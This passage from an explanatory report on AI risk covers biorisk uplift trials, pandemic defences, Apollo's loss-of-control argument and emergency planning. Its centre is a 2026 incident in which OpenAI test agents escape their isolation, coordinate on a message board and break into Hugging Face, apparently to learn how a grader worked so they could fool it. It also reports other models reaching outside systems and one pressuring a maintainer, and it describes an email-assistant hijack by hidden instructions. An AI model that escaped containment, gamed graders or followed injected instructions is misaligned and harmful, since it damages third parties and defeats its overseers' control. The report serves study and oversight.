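The delay matters because open-weight models have recently been about three to eight months behind the frontier. If the lag is similar in biology, then by the time the trial's results appeared, anyone could probably download a model about as capable as the ones it tested. If the trial had found a large and dangerous effect, the warning would have come too late for developers to keep that level of capability private.

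METR proposes running trials about twice a year, alongside quicker written tests of each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but METR thinks experienced teams could work faster. It considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

The proposal works best for models that stay under their developers' control, because developers can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows that a model is dangerous. Developers can't do this once people have downloaded the parameters, so open-weight models need testing before release. METR also wants developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

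Tests of newer models have mostly involved trained scientists and written work. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial in which PhD biologists with no experience of biological weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 kinds of error, any of which would have made the procedure fail.

The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these errors, and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. None of them produced a complete procedure, and the best attempts contained two fatal errors. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, fewer than those using its successor. The groups were small and worked under slightly different conditions, so these averages aren't a reliable way to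 rank models that are close in ability.

A later exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 tested how far AI could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Anthropic also found that people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into their work. These results suggest that AI may help trained biologists work outside their speciality before it makes complete novices dangerous.

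Models' scores on knowledge tests have also continued to improve. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, the model outscored every model previously tested. SecureBio also tests whether models can write code for laboratory robots. Robots that did more of the manual work would weaken the barrier that seems to have held back many of Active Site's participants.

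### What experts expect

Trials measure parts of the path to an attack, but governments also want to know how likely a disaster is. The largest study of expert opinion on this is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

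The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts were asked to suppose that AI had reached several stated capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If those rates stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

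Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025. They also thought the risk could fall back to about 0.4% if developers kept models closed and well protected against misuse and governments also made screening of DNA orders mandatory. Neither condition holds today, since capable open-weight models are available and many DNA suppliers have no legal duty to screen.

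In a follow-up, the institute surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial before they knew its results: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their predictions with the trial's results.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
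|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction overall | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, although the groups were too small to be sure that they differed. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Experts in the earlier study underestimated how quickly AI would master a written test, while experts in this one overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. They could have made both mistakes by assuming that test scores and practical ability are more closely connected than they are.

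Respondents to the follow-up also estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They thought it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the control group. But their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was only 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030.

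The two surveys are hard to reconcile. AI had already matched the virologists when the second survey began in the autumn of 2025, yet its initial median was 0.3%, well below the first survey's 1.5%. The surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, and the higher figure assumed other capabilities too. Even so, the difference suggests that people give less weight to a test result once they have seen how little it changes in practice.

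These forecasts are useful for learning which evidence experts consider important, but they are much less reliable as measurements of risk. In the first round of the follow-up, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Experience won't soon show which estimates were right, because even if the true risk were 1.5% a year, there would be an 86% chance of no such epidemic in a decade.

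### Defences that work against many pathogens

Governments can prepare for an epidemic without knowing how much AI helps novices, because some defences work against almost any disease that spreads between people. The main ones are detecting outbreaks early, protecting people from infection, cleaning indoor air and making vaccines quickly. Several take longer to build than the few months a new AI capability takes to spread, so governments have to start before they have a specific warning.

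Early detection gives the other defences more time. Doctors may notice a new disease only after many people have caught it, particularly if it starts with flu-like symptoms. Laboratories can look for it sooner by reading all the genetic material in sewage samples, rather than testing only for known pathogens. If infections in a hypothetical outbreak doubled every four days, finding it 20 days earlier would mean finding it when it was 32 times smaller.

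The United States launched a national sewage monitoring system in September 2020, about nine months after the first reports of Covid-19. The system first tracked a virus scientists had already identified. Searching for unknown viruses requires much more sequencing and people who can interpret the results, so a national network to do this would probably take at least a year or two to build.

Governments can provide protective equipment faster if they buy it in advance. A well-fitting respirator filters out airborne particles whatever virus they carry, and workers can reuse some models for months. Filling a warehouse might take a year, but waiting until an outbreak begins is much riskier because every country then wants the same equipment. American hospitals ran short of respirators in the spring of 2020, and regulators' emergency permission to clean and reuse disposable ones lasted until mid-2021.

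Ventilation and air filters reduce the amount of virus that people breathe in, and unlike masks they don't require everyone in a room to cooperate. Staff can set up a portable filter in minutes, but improving the air in a whole country's schools, offices and hospitals through better ventilation would take many years, because owners usually replace ventilation systems only when they renovate. It makes sense to start with hospitals and other places that have to stay open during a pandemic.

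Vaccines take longer to reach people than to design. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine about nine weeks later. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in December, nearly 11 months after the sequence was published, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Governments and vaccine developers now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

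One way to save time is to test vaccines before the outbreak. Cara (2026), in *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines*, reports that University of Cambridge scientists used AI to design a vaccine against many coronaviruses at once. In an early trial with healthy volunteers, the vaccine appeared safe and produced an immune response to several of these viruses. Larger trials, which could take years, still have to show that it prevents disease. Even if it does, it would protect only against coronaviruses, so the team hopes to develop similar vaccines for flu and Ebola.

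## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Terrorism and criminal hacking, by contrast, begin with someone who wants to do harm. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no warning of it, so the incident shows how an outside organisation copes when a developer loses control of its agents.

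### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack, then bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most its models could do. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with the safeguards on.

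Some of the tasks may be impossible. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they got past the isolation, and OpenAI's monitoring did not stop them. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

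Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the hacking. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and assumed that an automated grader would also check how they got the flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents got the flags, so they could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

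### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, agents start leaving each other notes and reach the internet. A team at OpenAI notices both around the end of this period. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
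| 4–7 July | The agents overload an internal service until it fails. OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it, rebuilds it and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | The agents regain contact with each other and with the internet. |
| 11–12 July | The agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
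| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and a monitoring tool raises an alert. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containing them. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

The first sighting came more than six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led it to act sooner. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered.

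OpenAI's security team connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion while responding to an attack on OpenAI's own systems, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The team had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised some of the credentials. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited the team with discovering the activity, which is true only in a narrow sense.

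Hugging Face noticed much sooner, but too late to prevent serious access. The agents first ran their own commands on its servers on a Saturday and had administrator access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours later. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that several security tools raised alerts, but the company didn't prioritize them highly enough or connect them while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

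### The damage

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. But the only customer content they accessed was five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline (2026). The company found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software.

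Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens too, as a precaution, and said the company had reported the attack to law enforcement.

The agents also got into one account on each of four other online services. They used two of these accounts to support the attack and only read the contents of the other two. Those affected included a customer of the cloud company Modal, but not Modal's own platform.

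The intrusion was probably a "deviation" on Stix and colleagues' three-level scale for loss of control, because the harm was modest and Hugging Face contained it within about two and a half days. The next one may not be as mild, because much of what limited the damage had little to do with anyone's defences.

### Why the harm stayed small

The harm was limited probably mainly because the agents were looking for material about the test, not attempting ransom or sabotage. Whenever an agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the action, according to Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

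This restraint was unreliable, though. A few agents called the hacking unethical and refused to take part, but over 90% of those already established on the message board joined in. One hesitated because its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The agents also gained write access to some of Hugging Face's private code. A criminal group with the same access could have tried to plant malware in products that other companies install.

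The agents' limited ability did much less to protect Hugging Face. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, but the agents tried so many routes that some worked. Hugging Face thinks a capable human attacker could have exploited the same weaknesses, such as overly broad access permissions and credentials that stayed valid for too long. The agents made mistakes that a human team might have avoided. They got in each other's way and, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, never found a general way to fool the grader. One agent mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and waited for it to recover.

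Hugging Face ended the intrusion after AI tools that sort through its security alerts spotted the attack. Staff cut off the agents' access and contacted Modal to close the route the agents were using. To find out what the agents had done, staff first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. AISI had tested the same model as a possible tool for attackers.

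An AI company can set up a large model at short notice, but few hospitals or water companies could. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves, and to test it, before they need it.

Hugging Face was also lucky that a large share of the agents, including some of the attack's most important coordinators, suddenly stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Activity had therefore fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Without that interruption, the company might have faced hundreds of agents with administrator access for another day and a half.

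### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and the contents of the main message board. They estimate that they saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They could not query the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly.

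OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. That period left out the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread and how well OpenAI had responded. Those questions matter most for resilience, and the August reports leave the public relying on the two companies' own accounts to answer them.

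Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of the material, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but couldn't rule that out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that in some judgement calls they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

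One online critic faulted OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom that American investigators have after a plane crash, required by law if companies won't agree. The complaint about scope seems fair, but OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it a much fuller set of transcripts for the last visit. The investigators' finding about the agents' motives also differs from what OpenAI emphasized.

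Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report also leaves out the exact instructions researchers gave the agents. These instructions would help outsiders judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits. Wijk and colleagues report only that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one specified flaw.

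### Similar incidents elsewhere

Other AI developers' tests also reached real systems. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the targets were real, and found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, and news reports in September described Google's Gemini getting into three companies' systems.

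In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and the hacking safeguards off, and it reported no resulting harm. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack after being told that the target was a real and unrelated person.

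These incidents had different causes, so no single fix would have prevented them all. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, a mistake left Anthropic's models without a working barrier, and the British testers had chosen to allow internet access. The OpenAI case also involved an unusually large number of agents working together, though Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

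### Had anyone foreseen an attack like this?

AI safety researchers and policy analysts had warned in general terms of such incidents for years, as Fortune (2026) noted the day after OpenAI's admission. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI isolated its tests partly because a model might try to make unauthorised outside connections. But it had not expected separate agents to pool their discoveries, and pooling them let the agents achieve things that even a long-running agent probably could not have done alone.

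Outsiders' threat models were further from what happened. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI first got in touch as a possible victim. Models of misuse risk also leave out this kind of incident. The formula used by Murray and colleagues starts with the number of attackers, and a company running a safety test would not be counted.

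The details surprised even specialists. One investigator wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI shut down the research model and tightened the isolation of its tests. When models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of their written reasoning. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

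OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than the better monitoring. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task. But researchers can't always use that set-up, because some tests are meant to show what a model does without such protections.

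Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers expected more incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion even with stronger controls. The intrusion also strengthened calls to slow AI development.

Reporting improved partly because of outside pressure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its full report a month later. It also gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders, which could make models less likely to refuse to help during an attack.

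METR wants AI companies to log every incident of this kind and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI plans to specify which staff can stop a test and who coordinates warnings to affected outsiders, "where appropriate". A warning before 11 July would have helped Hugging Face most. At that point, OpenAI already knew that its agents had seized control of an internal service, but it did not know that they were about to attack anyone else.

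## The argument that society will become vulnerable to loss of control

OpenAI's agents did little damage at Hugging Face, partly because they were only looking for material about a test. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published in November 2025 by Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts worse in the long run. It argues that AI systems will eventually have so much ability and access that one malfunction could cause a disaster, and that sooner or later one will.

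### What counts as a loss of control

The argument is about very large disasters. Stix and colleagues describe three degrees of severity (deviation, bounded and strict) but use "loss of control" only for the last two. They put the lower boundary of loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They got this figure by adjusting for inflation a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

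| Degree | Boundary | Example | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Under $1.4 billion and easy to stop | An AI coding system deletes a company's database, although its instructions forbid any changes | None given |
| Bounded | Over $1.4 billion, but people can eventually contain it | An AI security system locks out human administrators, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl | $13.3 trillion |
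| Strict | Permanent and affecting all of humanity | An AI system releases biological weapons and kills everyone | $543.5 trillion |

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications to find out what other researchers meant by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict, and all four strict scenarios ended in human extinction. The least costly of the 12 was a $3 billion theft by an AI system that copies itself onto other computers.

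The estimates are very rough. For the security system, Stix and colleagues asked what it would cost if Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria had struck the whole United States at once, and took the midpoint between $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion. They used the same cost estimate to rate both how severe each disaster was and how hard it would be to stop, so their scale can't distinguish a terrible disaster that ends in a day from a milder one that lasts for months. A society would prepare for these differently.

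### The argument step by step

In this argument, an AI system's affordances are what it can technically reach or use, such as the internet or a company's files. Its permissions are what its operators authorise it to do with them. For example, a system may be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read posts, not publish them.

1. AI systems will keep getting more capable, including in the skills that a loss of control would require.
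2. Economic and strategic pressure will lead people to use AI systems in higher-stakes settings, with more affordances and permissions.
3. Society will therefore reach a state of vulnerability, in which an AI system has, or could get for itself, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if it malfunctioned.
4. Nobody can guarantee that such a system will never malfunction. Its goals may differ from what people intended (misalignment), or it may simply go wrong as other software does (pure malfunction).
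5. A loss of control will therefore happen eventually, unless safeguards hold it off indefinitely.

The forecast about capabilities is the safest part of the argument. When Stix and colleagues were writing, experts broadly agreed that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, but that was before Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face intrusion. Researchers still disagree about which skills a loss of control would require, including whether an AI system would need to be able to copy itself, so nobody can say how close today's models are.

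There is also real pressure to widen AI's access. MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* lists competitive pressure among the threats that could do the most harm within five years. But people can withhold access, and sometimes do for a long time. Autopilots have handled most of each airline flight for decades, and airlines would save money with fewer pilots, yet regulators still require two in the cockpit of a large passenger jet. Stix and colleagues themselves think society should never let AI directly control nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

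A country that keeps AI away from the controls of its power grid protects that grid even if its neighbours are less careful. It can't protect itself this way from a strict loss of control, which could start in one country and affect all of them. AI systems may also get access that nobody meant to give them. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) reports that AI agents belonging to four leading developers broke into hundreds of company and government systems in 2026.

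The step from vulnerability to disaster is partly true by definition. Stix and colleagues define a state of vulnerability as one in which a malfunction is enough to cause a loss of control, so the main dispute is whether society will ever reach such a state. Many malfunctions are harmless. For example, when users asked some older OpenAI models about one very rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. A malfunction can cause a disaster only if the system keeps acting on something important, or if the system stops and many people depend on it.

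A malfunction in ordinary software can be expensive even when nobody intends harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, whose software had deep access to the machines it ran on, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crash grounded flights and cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, but staff got most of the machines working again within days.

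Stix and colleagues also rely on a principle of caution, arguing that society should assume a malfunction will happen because nobody can prove in advance that it never will. That is a reasonable rule for planning, but it doesn't show that a disaster is likely. Engineers can't prove that a dam will never burst either, so they estimate how often one might burst and decide whether that risk is acceptable. Stix and colleagues conclude that, without a guarantee, "every deployment is a roll of the dice", but they don't estimate how often a malfunction might happen.

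### How a small yearly chance adds up

Suppose that the chance of a loss of control is *p* in any one year. The chance of getting through that year safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So, if the years are independent:

chance of at least one loss of control = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
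|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

The argument is therefore compatible with very different timescales for "eventually". If the chance of losing control is 5% a year, a loss of control becomes more likely than not after 14 years, but at 0.1% a year this takes nearly 700 years.

If defences improve faster than the danger grows, *p* falls. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the chance that a loss of control ever happens is about 9.5%. If it falls more slowly, to half of 1% in the second year, a third of 1% in the third and so on, a loss of control is certain eventually. But it would take about 10^30 years to become more likely than not, which is too long to matter for planning.

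Stix and colleagues expect *p*, the yearly chance of loss of control, to rise because capability and access are both growing. If *p* started at 0.1% and doubled every year, the chance of at least one loss of control within ten years would be 72%, compared with 1% if *p* stayed the same.

The years may not be independent either. Nobody knows what *p* is, and every year without a loss of control is some evidence that it is low. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is 1%, but the chance of a loss of control within a century is 43%, compared with 63% if *p* were known to be 1%, and it never rises above 50% however long the period.

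The harm from a bounded loss of control depends a lot on whether AI systems fail separately or together. If 1,000 hospitals each rely on an AI system with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, about ten hospitals fail in a typical year and their neighbours can take the patients. If all 1,000 use the same model and it has a hidden flaw, there might instead be a 1% chance each year that they all fail at once. The average is still ten a year, but no health service could cope with losing every hospital at the same time.

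The near-certainty of a failure is much less alarming if failures are separate and recoverable. Japan, for example, is sure to have more large earthquakes, and it prepares for them. Each failure can also teach people how to prevent the next, which lowers *p*. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, so a country's gains from AI will be what remains after the damage from accidents and misuse. This reasoning doesn't apply to a strict loss of control, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

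### Why more capable AI is harder to plan for

According to Stix and colleagues, growing capability also weakens threat modelling and risk profiling, which people use to anticipate harm. A threat model can include only the routes to harm that its builders think of. A more capable AI system might get round its constraints, or cause harm by a route that experts had considered improbable. Stix and colleagues called this speculative, but the Hugging Face intrusion has since provided an example, because OpenAI had not expected separate agents to pool their discoveries.

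Risk profiles also go out of date quickly. A company may replace the model inside a product, connect the product to another system or let it act without approval, each of which alters the risk. If every such change counts as a new trial, *n* grows much faster than the number of years.

Stix and colleagues also recommend threat modelling as a defence, which is in some tension with this argument. One way to reduce that tension is to start from what an AI system can reach instead of what it might try. A bank doesn't have to guess how an AI system could steal from its customers if the system has no route to their accounts. But OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no route to the internet, so operators also have to check that the limits work.

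### Limiting what an AI system can reach

Stix and colleagues therefore recommend limits that don't depend on knowing which capabilities are dangerous. Operators should first consider the deployment context, meaning what the system is for and where it will work. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes settings. Within a military setting, an AI system that transcribes old documents poses far less risk than one that helps to choose targets. Operators should then give the system only the affordances and permissions it needs for the task.

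Their own example is an AI assistant that reads and answers a person's email. The inbox is for newsletters and social plans, so the stakes are low. The designers initially plan to give the assistant the access in the first column below, then review each item.

| Planned access | What could go wrong | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | The assistant gets a wide range of possible actions that it doesn't need for answering email | No internet access |
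| Deleting emails | The user loses messages for good | Archiving only |
| The user's files | The assistant attaches a confidential document | One folder that only the user can fill, or the user's approval before each email goes out |
| All past emails | The assistant tells one contact what another wrote | The current conversation only |
| The calendar | The assistant reveals a private appointment | Free and busy times without details |
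| Downloading attachments | Malware infects the computer | No downloads, or only safer types of file |

These restrictions make the assistant less useful. If it can see only the current conversation, for instance, it can't look up what someone promised last month. The user might let it ask for more access, but people tend to approve such requests without thinking. The designers should repeat the exercise if they switch to a more capable model or the user starts receiving confidential email.

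Stix and colleagues expect this approach to work for a while and then weaken. As AI systems get better, each restriction sacrifices more usefulness, and a company or army that keeps its restrictions may fall behind a rival that drops them. Future systems might also persuade people to give them more access, or find a way around the limits. Each small relaxation could have a sensible reason, such as a user wanting last month's promise looked up or a grid operator wanting faster repairs.

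If society does reach a state of vulnerability, they want it to keep that state in "perennial suspension", with enough testing, monitoring, containment and emergency planning that a malfunction never becomes a disaster. They admit that this would be hard to sustain, and that people might not know whether the safeguards were working or society had just been lucky.

### When attackers hijack the AI system

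When an organisation gives an AI system more access, it exposes itself to people who want to misuse that system. Adopting AI can therefore increase an organisation's risk even if its attackers learn nothing new.

Stix and colleagues mostly leave out this kind of danger. They mention that misuse could cause a malfunction but don't pursue the idea, and in their email example they explicitly set aside the possibility of someone hijacking the assistant.

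An attacker can hijack an email assistant simply by sending a message with hidden instructions, such as an order to forward the user's contracts, which the assistant follows as if they came from the user. This works because the assistant can read messages from strangers, open private files and send email. If it lacks any one of those abilities, the attacker can't get the files that way. Several of the restrictions in the table would therefore protect against theft as well as malfunctions. That gives companies a reason to adopt them now, even if they doubt that AI will ever escape human control.

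### Planning for an emergency

Stix and colleagues want emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into action. Governments were far from having them in July 2025, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study by the think tank RAND. The study found that governments and developers had no shared way of analysing the risk and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and models may behave differently in tests than in real use. Firewalls and malware detection might not be enough to contain an AI system, especially if it had gained control of many resources before anyone noticed.

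Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write procedures for escalating a warning and practise them regularly. They also wanted governments to consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and track computing resources. The Hugging Face intrusion, a year later, supports their emphasis on escalation, because OpenAI's staff had received an alert two weeks beforehand and let the test continue.

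A threshold is hard to set if control is lost slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will most likely happen gradually. At Level 5 on its severity scale, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain, so a plan that waits for Level 5 would start too late. Governments could instead agree on triggers that are easy to observe, such as an AI system running on servers that its operator doesn't control, or an operator failing to stop a system within an hour.

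*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) covers loss of control and misuse, and defines a catastrophe as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. It describes preparedness as measures that make a catastrophe less likely, which is closer to prevention than to response. It also notes that in 2025 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, added "prevent loss of control" to the principles in its AI safety framework. This addition may make it easier for China and Western governments to discuss the problem, but it doesn't specify what to do in an emergency.

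Several groups have rehearsed the decisions that leaders would face:

- Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs of a RAND exercise in which a mock version of the US National Security Council's top committee had to recommend a response.
- Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis.
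- CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on cyber defence that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran with members of two congressional committees. It took place on 21 July 2026.
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, drew up playbooks for a biological scenario. They propose better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, more disease surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence work.

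Exercises like these can shorten the decision delay, because officials who have already argued about who may order a shutdown won't have to start that argument during a crisis. They are less useful for testing whether the shutdown would work. Officials in a tabletop exercise can order a company to disconnect its AI system, but only a technical drill would show whether the company can do it. The biological proposals also have to be in place before a crisis, because a disease surveillance network takes time to build.

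Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI developers are also running war games, though these seem to prepare them for a different problem, a political revolt against their products.

In a "pre-mortem", people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what caused it. Harvard's Belfer Center published one on 15 October 2026, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which is about misuse, not loss of control. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that also appear in some laws on frontier AI.

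The computer scientist Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, told Pazzanese that the attackers would probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major attack. The claim that a loss of control will happen eventually isn't falsifiable, because its supporters can always say that the disaster is still to come. Casper hopes the work will help prevent the first attack or, failing that, lead to a better-informed debate afterwards, so that there isn't a second or third.

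## Company capability thresholds and risk reports

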